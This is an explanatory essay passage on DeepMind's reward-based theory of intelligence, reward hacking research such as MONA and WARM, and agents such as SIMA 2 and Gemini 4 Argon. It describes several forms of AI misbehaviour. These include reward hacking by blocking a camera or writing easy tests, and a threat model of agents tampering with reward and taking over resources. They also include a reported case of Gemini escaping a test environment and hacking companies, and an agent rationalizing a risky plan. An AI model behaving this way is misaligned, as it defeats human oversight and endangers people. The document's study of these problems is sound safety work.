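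Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg, who was by then at DeepMind, and Veness tried to build a practical test from Υ, using a sample of randomly generated programs as the environments. They argued that the field would lack reliable ways to measure progress without a more precise definition of intelligence.

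A deeper problem is that K depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching languages changes K by at most a constant, which they expected to be small. But the constant is in an exponent, so a 10-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a perverse choice of language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score, and concluded that the measure is subjective. The formula is therefore better as a statement of what Legg means by intelligence than as a way to measure it.

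### AIXI, the perfect agent

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter devised before he and Legg defined the measure. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far and gives simpler ones more weight. If environments with complexities of 3 and 6 have predicted its experience equally well, it gives the first eight times the weight. It then considers every sequence of actions it could take and every possible response, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, even in principle, but it has theoretical value because Hutter proved that it eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. AIXI explores and plans without being told to, whenever that leads to more reward. Its only goal is reward, and the mathematics treats a reward for curing a disease the same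 as a reward for causing one.

### From Atari to AlphaZero

DeepMind's game-playing systems were practical attempts at the same kind of agent. Legg, Hassabis, David Silver and Kavukcuoglu all co-wrote the 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN, which played Atari games. DQN estimated how much reward each possible move would eventually bring. If its estimate for a move was 8 points, but the move gained 1 point and led to a position with an estimated 9 more, training would push the first estimate up towards 10. (This example ignores the slight discount DQN applied to later rewards.) DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the 49 games.

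DQN scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before earning any points. DQN's early moves were mostly random and never got that far, so it had no reward to learn from.

AlphaGo avoided this problem at the start by learning to predict human players' moves in about 30 million positions from Go games. It then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Expert commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move later proved key to winning. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, points out that human judges might well have given such a move a thumbs-down. A system that learned only from their approval would then have learned not to play it.

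AlphaZero started with only the rules and used no human games. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search used these suggestions to look further ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final results, so the next search started from better suggestions. The same method mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

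This is very good evidence that a simple reward can produce sophisticated abilities that nobody programmed. But a game has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and it can be simulated millions of times without hurting anyone. The controller that shaped plasma in the Swiss tokamak also learned in a simulator. Most of the problems on Hassabis's list have none of these advantages.

### "Reward is enough"

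In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then DeepMind employees, extended the lesson of the games to intelligence in general. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning.

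The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is not being hungry. To keep its hunger low, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, store them, remember where they are, and bluff about their location so other squirrels don't steal them. The squirrel needs perception, memory and social intelligence for a single goal. AI researchers have usually studied these abilities separately, each with its own objective, and then struggled to combine them. An agent that developed them in pursuit of one reward would already have them integrated.

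Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward hardly matters. If an agent earned a point for each round pebble it collected, doing this very well could require it to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and "build a corporation that collects pebbles". They think even battery life would be a sufficient goal for AGI in a rich enough environment. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence instead adds up an agent's results in many environments with many different goals.

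The argument makes two claims, the first of which is hard to deny. If a squirrel needs memory to avoid hunger, then a squirrel that avoids hunger has memory. This is close to true by definition, which is probably why Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim was so vague as to be "almost meaningless". The second, bolder claim is the conjecture that powerful agents would in practice acquire general intelligence by trial and error. That could be false, and Silver and colleagues say they can't guarantee how much experience such an agent would need. Evolution, which they describe as maximising reproductive success, took billions of years and an entire planet.

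They reply that a learner can get more than reward from its experience, by predicting what it will observe next and by watching other agents, as a baby watches its mother. These methods speed up learning, but they make reward less central to the explanation. An agent that learned most of what it knew by predicting text, and then used reward to decide what to do with that knowledge, would fit the hypothesis and also look a lot like a modern language model.

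The pebble example has a troubling implication that the paper doesn't dwell on. If almost any reward can produce general intelligence, an agent's intelligence is no evidence that its goal is sensible. The pebble collector persuades people and builds companies because both bring in pebbles, and it would have the same reason to get around anyone who tried to stop it.

### Learning from experience, with feedback from users

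By 2025 language models were the dominant form of AI, and they learned mainly from human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that this approach was reaching its limits. Developers had used, or would soon use, most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model, and new theorems and scientific breakthroughs weren't in existing text. Silver and Sutton therefore expected agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

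Unlike the chatbots of the time, which started each conversation afresh, such agents would keep learning for months or years. They would also act on the world directly, for example by running a laboratory's robotic arm, and plan with a *world model*, a learned simulation that predicts the effects of their actions. They might stop reasoning in human language if they found something more efficient.

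The most important difference is where reward comes from. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of whether an answer is good. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement", because people rate the answer before anyone has seen its effects. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure those effects. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who eats the cake and reports how it tastes, but not from an expert who only reads the recipe.

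Their best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof supports the claim that experience can take a system well beyond its human examples. However, it needed those examples to get started, and few fields have anything as reliable as a proof checker.

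To let people choose the goals, Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one number. The user's feedback would then adjust the network. For example, the reward might begin as one point for every 1,000 steps and one for every hour of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and four hours' sleep would score 24, and one with 9,000 steps and eight hours' sleep would score 17, so the agent would push the user towards exhaustion. If the user complained and the network raised sleep to four points an hour, the scores would become 36 and 41, and the agent would recommend the more restful day.

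In this way a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning. The proposal also tries to keep people in charge of the goal while the agent chooses the steps. But it works best when the user can recognise bad results quickly and the damage is easy to undo. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a science agent working on global warming could take its reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. These levels change slowly, and an agent could reduce them in disastrous ways, such as shutting down power stations, long before the feedback arrived.

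Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that abandon human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. Learning in the real world also takes time, since even a drug designed with AI has to go through trials, and this could slow any runaway self-improvement.

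### Goals that one number can't express

Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal (as worded in lecture slides from McGill University, 2022). Silver and colleagues distinguish this from their own hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent would develop while pursuing a reward. The reward hypothesis still matters a great deal if people are supposed to direct AGI by choosing its reward.

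David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some goals can't be expressed with the standard form of reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. For example, no such reward can make a robot cross two rooms by keeping left in both or right in both, with either choice allowed, but never switching sides. If keeping left earns more in the second room, a robot that kept right in the first gains by switching, and the reverse is true if keeping right earns more. If both earn the same, the robot loses nothing by switching.

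The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on what the robot did in the first room. *Reward is enough* allows the environment to depend on the whole history, so the proof shows a limit of a common way of writing rewards but does not refute the theory.

*Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) and a longer journal reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, raise a more practical objection. Both propose that agents keep separate scores for separate objectives. If a kitchen robot earns one point for each clean dish and loses 50 for injuring someone, it will injure someone if doing so lets it clean 51 more dishes. A larger penalty increases the number of dishes needed to outweigh an injury, but enough dishes still will. With a separate score for safety, designers could require a minimum level of safety before clean dishes counted.

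Silver and colleagues had already argued that a single number can represent different trade-offs and attitudes to risk. A designer could, for instance, give the robot no reward for the whole day if anyone got hurt. The disagreement is therefore more about whether designers can work out the right trade-offs in advance than about mathematics, and experience with much simpler systems suggests they often can't. Sutton still favoured a single reward in a 2025 talk, mainly because he wanted a simple system, according to notes by the blogger galtay.

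### Agents that cheat

*Reward hacking* means obtaining reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In 2017 DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. This kind of error is easy to see and correct, at least in a simulation.

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne described a much more dangerous version in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. From the agent's experience, the reward could equally well depend on the number on the box or on whatever the camera sees. A capable agent would have good reason to find out which, and could do so by holding a piece of paper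 with a high number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned that it can get high reward by controlling what the camera sees, without improving the world.

The agent would still need to stop anyone from taking the paper away. If it already had a 99% chance of keeping its reward, more guards or more energy might raise that to 99.9%, and a pure maximiser would always consider the increase worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues, who include the inventor of AIXI, conclude that an agent this capable would probably compete with people for resources, with catastrophic results. Their conclusion rests on several assumptions, most of which they accept are open to dispute. One is that the agent has no strong bias towards the explanation its designers had in mind.

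Silver and Sutton respond to a related worry, that an agent might turn everything into paperclips, by arguing that people would show concern and the system would correct the reward before it was too late. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them, and admit that it can't guarantee perfect alignment. Their answer is reasonable for agents that people can still overrule, but it doesn't really meet Cohen and colleagues' argument, because an agent could falsify the user's feedback too. An agent rewarded for satisfied users can get its reward by serving them well, misleading them, or taking over the form they fill in.

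Alex Turner, the safety researcher who later resigned over Google's Pentagon agreement, disputed a different part of the argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He pointed out that training uses reward to strengthen the behaviour that preceded it, which doesn't mean the trained system will pursue reward. A robot rewarded for washing dishes may just acquire a tendency to wash dishes. If it never tampers with the camera during training, training never strengthens tampering. This is a good reason not to assume that real systems will behave like AIXI, but it is only partly reassuring. An agent that explores widely may well discover tampering, and an agent with an accidental goal is not obviously safer than one that seeks reward.

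### Google DeepMind's attempts to prevent reward hacking

In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to prevent planned cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an early step if it leads to reward later, so it can strengthen a step that sets up a later cheat. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") rewards each step based only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of whether it looks like a good idea, so later rewards have no effect on earlier steps.

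They compared the methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and the software got worse even as the reward went up. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this. In another, a simple grid world, an agent was meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more boxes, much as Cohen and colleagues' argument would suggest. MONA prevented this too, without anyone having to detect the cheating.

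Another Google DeepMind experiment dealt with faults in the reward itself. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and a language model trained on those predictions can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *WARM* (2024), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues averaged the parameters of several reward models so that the errors of any one would matter less. They then compared summaries from a language model trained with the averaged version and one trained with a single reward model. Another language model rated the first model's summary better in 79.4% of comparisons, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's biases.

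MONA is the more important result for the theory because it requires the overseer to see the point of a step in advance, which is the "prejudgement" that Silver and Sutton want to remove. An overseer who thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake would have trained the system not to play it. MONA can still be a good idea, since an unexpected plan in a hospital could hurt someone, unlike an unexpected move in Go. But it suggests that, at least for some tasks, a laboratory may have to choose between an agent that can surprise its makers and one that they can supervise.

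### How much of the theory is in Gemini

Gemini follows only part of this theory. Like other large language models, it first learns to predict human text and other data, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. *Reward is enough* says that learning from human data can't by itself produce a general intelligence able to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. That may still be true, but models trained on human data have far broader abilities than DeepMind's game-playing agents had. Silver and Sutton accept that those agents never progressed from simulations with one clear reward to open-ended real-world problems.

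Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a significant increase in the computing power devoted to it, with rewards based on answers that a program can verify and on other models' judgements. Verified answers provide something close to what Silver and Sutton mean by a grounded reward, but models' judgements don't, because they are made before anyone has seen the consequences. Gemini also doesn't learn continuously from its own experience in the world, as the agents they propose would.

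Sutton thinks this mixture can't go very far. In June 2026 he said that generative AI can't make real discoveries because the models imitate their training data and can't evaluate their own outputs, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*. AlphaEvolve is a fairly good counterexample, since Gemini proposed the programs that led to new mathematical results. Sutton could reply that a separate evaluator scored the programs and made discovery possible. If so, a language model and a source of reward can together discover things that neither would find alone, a more moderate conclusion than "reward is enough" or its opposite.

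The theory's main advocates have left Google DeepMind, which confirmed Silver's departure in January 2026. Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and that four of the six cofounders who joined later also came from Google DeepMind. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, with no pre-training. Such a system would be a much purer test of the theory than Gemini.

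Sutton had left DeepMind before the 2025 essay appeared. He helped to lead its laboratory in Edmonton until the company closed it, and joined the start-up Keen Technologies in September 2023. He is still a professor at the University of Alberta. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton's unusual views about whether machines should succeed us are separate from whether his account of learning is correct.

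Legg remains at Google DeepMind, but his current definition of AGI is quite different from Υ. It compares a system with what people can typically do, which makes it far easier to test, and it doesn't mention reward. He still describes AGI as an artificial agent. The laboratory therefore still aims to build a general system that acts to achieve goals, as in the theory, but it starts by training on human language, which Silver and Sutton consider a detour. This approach may have a safety advantage, because a model trained on human text has already learned something about what people mean and value, and can write its reasoning in words they can read. Both benefits become less certain the more its later training rewards results alone.

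## Universal assistants and agents trained in simulated worlds

Google DeepMind is bringing agents to the public without waiting for AGI. Hassabis set out the plan in May 2025, in Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*. He wanted to turn the Gemini app into an assistant that understands its user's situation and can "plan and take action on your behalf, across any device". It would do everyday tasks, take care of "our mundane admin" and recommend things the user might enjoy. He also mentioned scientific progress, but the product he described is an agent for personal tasks rather than a scientific tool.

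Hassabis thought the assistant would need a world model. He planned to extend Gemini 2.5 Pro so that it could make plans by simulating aspects of the world, as he thinks the brain does. For example, an assistant about to move someone's flight should foresee that the change would make them miss their hotel booking.

### From Astra and Mariner to Gemini 4 Argon

Project Astra, one of two research prototypes that supplied the assistant's early abilities, could follow live video, see a user's screen and remember what it had seen. Google has built these abilities into Gemini Live, the spoken version of the Gemini app. According to The Ticker, Hassabis has since talked about an assistant that "travels around with you in the real world", on phones, smart glasses and perhaps robots.

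Project Mariner's agents operated a web browser, and by May 2025 they could work on ten tasks at once, including making bookings and buying things. At first, only American subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the updated version. Mariner later contributed to the product Gemini Agent, according to Start Motion Media (2025).

A biologist decides whether to use an AlphaFold prediction, but a purchase made by an agent like Mariner takes effect at once. The user still chooses the goal, but she can decide what happens with the result only if the agent stops to ask her. She may also reasonably wonder whether the assistant recommended a hotel for her benefit or the hotel's, since Google earns most of its money from advertising.

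The most capable of these agents so far run on Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. When it became generally available on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu listed scientists among its users, along with developers, businesses and consumers.

Argon can work on one task for much longer than earlier Gemini models. According to *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026), it can write up to a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, in a single run, up from 64,000. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 750,000 words instead of 48,000. Much of this output is reasoning rather than text for the user, and it lets the model keep track of earlier decisions.

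Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete a 20-step task about 67% of the time, but a 200-step task only about 2% of the time. An agent that works for hours therefore has to detect and correct its own mistakes, and extra room for reasoning should help it do so.

Google's examples involve very different amounts of human direction. Argon helped Google's quantum computing researchers improve a published algorithm by 40% in a few minutes, and the researchers could then decide what to do with the result. This is close to Hassabis's idea of a scientific tool. But StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that a team of Argon agents studied performance data from across Google's computing infrastructure, then autonomously found and applied changes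 that freed more than 300 tebibytes (about 330 terabytes) of memory. Other Argon agents are translating old software into the programming language Rust, including more than 800,000 lines from the core of an operating system. Google audits and tests this new code, partly by hand, before using it.

Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions while it works and can stop a task if the model goes beyond what the user intended, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a full run, so other programs must do most of the monitoring. The user remains in charge only if those programs detect what she would object to.

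People still seem to be involved in the work that matters most for control. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly. This is Google's assessment of its own model.

### Generating worlds with Genie 3

An inexperienced agent could do a lot of damage by practising with real bank accounts or robots, so Google DeepMind trains some of its agents in simulated worlds. These used to be video games and research simulators that programmers built by hand.

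Genie 3 is a world model that generates such environments from a written description or a picture. If someone asks for a sweet shop and presses the key to move forward, Genie 3 generates the next view, with the shelves a little closer. It does this in real time, so a person or an agent can explore the shop. No programmer has to model the shelves or write rules for how they look from each angle.

An agent can use a world model to try out an action before taking it in the real world, or to learn from experience that would be slow or dangerous to collect there. Researchers can also test agents in newly generated worlds, which the agents can't have memorised. The main weakness is that a generated world can look right but behave wrongly. For example, a robot that learned to walk on a simulated floor may fall over if the real floor is more slippery.

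### How SIMA 2 compares with people

SIMA 2 (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) acts in these worlds. The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) had about 600 basic skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder, and did tasks that took about ten seconds. SIMA 2 is built on a small Gemini model, so it can also reason about a broader goal and talk to the user. It sees the same screen as a human player and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal data.

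The SIMA Team (2025), whose members include Hassabis and Legg, trained SIMA 2 mostly on recordings of people playing video games. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so that the model could learn which words led to which actions. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

SIMA 2 completed 65% of its test tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The researchers measured success in three ways. In research simulators, they could look up whether the agent had, for example, lifted the cube. Commercial games don't usually reveal such information, so for many tasks a program read the on-screen messages. Where neither method worked, five people watched a video of each attempt and judged it. Some tests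 also failed an agent that kept acting after it had finished, since a useful assistant has to stop when the task is done.

The result is impressive, but it comes from games SIMA 2 had trained on. Time limits also made the comparison with people more favourable to SIMA 2. The players were experienced, but some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people often ran out of time because of slow connections or brief inattention. They did better when the researchers removed the limits.

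Two unfamiliar games provide a better test of generality. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in both Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. People who had never played the games succeeded on 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. These figures cover only each person's first attempts, because people learned how a game worked within two or three tasks. The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison between people and agents, partly because they failed for different reasons.

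The team also tested Gemini models that hadn't been trained on gameplay. The larger one, Gemini Pro, completed only 7% of the tasks, and the small one on which SIMA 2 is built completed 3.2%. General knowledge evidently isn't enough for a model to act well in a simulated world. After training, SIMA 2 also scored 15.4% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, but losing almost a fifth of its science score would be a serious drawback in a system meant to help scientists. The team's solution was to have Gemini Pro do the harder reasoning and give SIMA 2 instructions.

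That combination can lead an agent to disobey a later instruction because it is still following an earlier one. One user told the agent to do the opposite of everything he said from then on. When he asked it to close the inventory, the agent said it would open it instead. It was following his instructions correctly, but developers need to make sure that "stop" always takes priority.

### Learning from its own attempts

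SIMA 2 can also improve without new human examples. One Gemini model looks at the game and suggests a task that SIMA 2 can probably manage. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played for hours.

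These scores may reflect some reward hacking, since SIMA 2 had trained to get high scores from the same model. There is some better evidence that doesn't depend on the model's scores. The researchers let another version of SIMA 2 practise on tasks that Gemini chose, then gave it step-by-step instructions for advancing through the game. Within an hour it built a shelter, which neither the original SIMA 2 nor its predecessor had managed.

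Finally, the researchers repeated the process inside worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and often improved by 25 points or more. It also got better at most of the test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it hadn't practised there. In this experiment AI models supplied the world, the tasks, the agent and the judge, while people designed the process and chose its overall purpose.

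This could in principle continue indefinitely, so the SIMA Team sees it as a step towards agents that never stop learning. But SIMA 2 still has a short memory and struggles with long tasks. Google DeepMind hopes to make progress on both with EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have built alliances and a shared economy over more than 20 years. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) say that agents in the game would have to remember what they learned and plan over weeks, months or even years. The first experiments will use an offline copy, away from the players.

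Hassabis also thinks these abilities are among those still missing for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems he identified in April 2026, and attributes part of his confidence in AGI's early arrival to progress with agents.

### From games to robots

The company built Gemini Robotics, its family of models for controlling robots, in a similar way to SIMA 2, by training a Gemini model to turn images and instructions into actions. Frederic Besse, an engineer on SIMA 2, told reporters that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of what to do and low-level control of its joints and wheels. SIMA 2 mainly practises the first, because pressing a key to walk is much easier than moving a leg. The team hopes SIMA 2's skills will transfer to robots, but has tested it only in virtual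 worlds.

Argon has now controlled some real machines. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how it learned to put drink cans in a pedal bin using Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Argon first built a copy of the bin in a physics simulator and practised balancing on three legs there. Then it had the real robot step on the pedal and drop a can inside. The user required two other agents to check the positions of the foot and hand first.

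In another demonstration, Argon directed simulated hands in a video world model to spell its name with letter tiles. Rao says that Argon is accelerating progress towards "physical AGI" and that it scored 87% on a test of spatial reasoning. But neither the test nor a video of one success shows how often a robot would finish a job. That rate matters because a household robot that dropped one item in ten would be annoying at best, and dangerous if it was carrying a pan of hot oil.

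### Why science might need world models too

Hassabis argues that scientists need simulations for the same reason agents do. In a 2026 interview he pointed out that governments can't run controlled experiments on an economy, so they make decisions affecting millions of people and find out years later whether they were wrong. With an accurate enough simulation, they could try each option many times first. He hopes for a "virtual cell" that would let biologists test drugs this way. AlphaGo similarly played out possible moves before choosing one.

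This is a strong argument for building better simulators, but it doesn't require pairing them with an agent. A biologist could use a virtual cell to predict what happens when a drug blocks a protein, then decide for herself whether to test the prediction in the lab. The simulator would be a tool in the same sense as AlphaFold.

An agent becomes useful when there are too many experiments for a person to choose each one. If a virtual cell could run a million experiments a day, a biologist choosing them by hand would leave it idle almost all the time. A planning system could decide what to try next and show her only the best results. As long as it acted only inside the simulation, its mistakes would mostly waste computing time. The scientific argument for world models is not enough to decide whether it should also be allowed to order chemicals or operate laboratory equipment.

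Science also needs more accuracy than games do. A player won't care if a generated waterfall splashes slightly wrong, but a small error in a virtual cell could make a poisonous drug look safe. This is one reason Hassabis still expects real experiments to be necessary.

### "Smart tools" and a practice run for AGI

In the same 2026 interview, the interviewer asked Hassabis what personality an AI should have. Hassabis called the systems his company was building "really smart tools" and said people should treat them that way for now. He said a system that helped people with psychological matters would be more like a companion, and that developers needed to be careful about taking that step.

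Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) nevertheless calls the agent an "interactive gaming companion" and says that using it felt like working with one. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a teammate in a video game is not a confidant. But Hassabis's distinction is about a user's emotional relationship with the system, not about who makes the decisions. The Argon agents that changed the memory settings in Google's data centres weren't companions to anyone, but they still chose and carried out their own actions.

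In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, from May 2026, he said the coming year of agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He thought Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had already been a good warning because it caught governments and businesses unprepared. He called current coding agents "soft self-improvement" because they make the engineers who build AI more productive but don't yet improve AI on their own.

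The comparison suggests that he expects AGI to act for people much as agents do, but with far greater ability. It is also a sensible way to prepare if the early failures are small and people have time to learn from them. By October he expected AGI in two to three years, which leaves little time for such failures to happen and for people to learn from them.

That month he told the summit in Dublin that people want agents because they are "way more useful", but that their ability to act also increases the risks. He mentioned recent incidents in which autonomous agents had hacked computer systems. He didn't consider them major, but said they showed that the systems were "not healthy yet", Cybernews reported. He wanted companies and governments to build secure test environments, learn about containment from experts in nuclear and biological safety, and give defenders access to powerful models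 before the public. Google had done this with Argon, which it offered to trusted cyber defenders first.

Containment suits an agent practising in a copy of EVE Online or a generated sweet shop. It is much harder to apply to the universal assistant, which needs access to its user's messages, accounts and devices. Each permission the user grants makes the assistant more useful but increases the harm it could do if it misunderstood them.

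## Legg's proposal for AGI that reasons about ethics

In October 2023, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that trying to keep a very capable system safe by containing or limiting it was "probably not a winning strategy". Events in 2026 gave his view some support. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several cases of AI agents attacking outside computer systems, including one in which Google's Gemini broke out of another organisation's test environment and hacked multiple companies.

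Legg wants to build a system that is ethical from the start and can work out for itself what it ought to do. He told Patel that the idea might be slightly naive. In December 2023, in a short talk called *System Two Safety*, he suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI may be "to do the obvious thing" (Legg, 2023). He asked anyone who thought it was a terrible idea to come and tell him why. By the time he returned to the proposal on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he saw it as a possible way to make even a superintelligence ethical.

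### Fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

Legg told Patel that a language model giving its first response is "blurting out the first thing", like System 1. He thinks training on ratings from people or another model helps, but he compares it to training yourself out of a bad habit. The training corrects the model in a limited number of situations out of an enormous range, so it probably won't be robust. He wants the system to stop and think about a difficult decision, as a sensible person would.

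Simple rules aren't enough either. Lying is usually wrong, but Legg points out that a lie could save someone's life if bad people were coming to get them. Models now write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, so anyone who asks one a moral question can see how it handles such complications.

### The parts of the proposal

In the talk, Legg says a safe AGI should be at least as ethical as "a competent, highly ethical person". He admits that people should aim for a higher standard, but says such a person wouldn't try to turn the world into paperclips. He then asks what a system would need to be at least this ethical.

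The AGI Legg proposes needs a model of the world at least as good as a person's, so that it can predict what its actions will do. It also has to understand human ethics in general, and its makers have to tell it which values to follow. It needs reliable step-by-step reasoning as well. In a "cognitive loop", the system would then consider its options, predict their consequences, judge them against its values and carry out the most ethical option. This is rather like AIXI, the theoretical perfect agent, with ethical judgement in place of reward.

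Human checks are an important part of what Legg told Patel, though he didn't mention them in the talk. People would question the system at length about ethics, and after release they would constantly review its decisions and the reasoning behind them.

Most of these requirements are abilities that would make any AI more useful. Legg thinks this is an advantage, because an agent with good values but a poor grasp of the world would make mistakes that no competent person would.

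### A faster battery test

Suppose a laboratory is testing how 60 experimental batteries fail when they overheat. Burning batteries give off toxic gas, so technicians heat one a day in a sealed chamber. The head of the laboratory asks a research agent for a faster method. The quickest method is to heat ten a day in the yard, next to a public footpath.

The agent's world model should predict that gas may drift over the footpath. If the chance of injuring someone is 1% a day, the chance over six days is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9%. But if the agent doesn't know about the footpath, it will see no danger and could approve the plan even if every later step works perfectly.

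An AGI that understands ethics should recognize that the passers-by haven't agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the test. An agent with a cruder ethics might decide the risk is worth taking because better batteries will help millions of people. Hannah Fry raised this kind of problem on the podcast. Saving as many lives as possible works quite well as a rule for driverless cars, but a doctor can't sacrifice one healthy patient to save five others.

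Step-by-step reasoning should find options nobody mentioned, such as renting two more sealed chambers and finishing in 20 days. It could also help the agent rationalize using the yard. For example, if its rules forbid any risk above 2%, it might check each day separately, find a 1% risk each time, and approve all six days.

A safety officer who reads the reasoning could spot that mistake, or notice that the agent never mentioned the footpath. But this works only if she has time to read the reasoning and the agent has written down what it is really doing.

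### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Patel's main objection was that a system could understand the effects of its actions and still aim for the wrong ones. He noted that a model's training data will presumably include Mao's books too, and asked how anyone could ensure that it follows the ethics people choose instead of Mao's. Legg answered that people have to specify the principles and then check that the system consistently follows them.

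Patel also asked how people could be confident that a superhuman model would keep its values. Legg said it should, because a system that bases all its decisions on good values wouldn't take actions that undermine them. This is plausible for a system that has good values, but a system with bad values would have the same reason to keep them.

The talk has a similar gap, because Legg makes a good case that a safe AGI needs an accurate world model, reliable reasoning and clear values, but relies on the loop to make it act on them. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau distinguishes what a neural network has learned from what it uses to make a decision. Training a model on ethics books will improve what it has learned about ethics, but may not change what it uses to make decisions.

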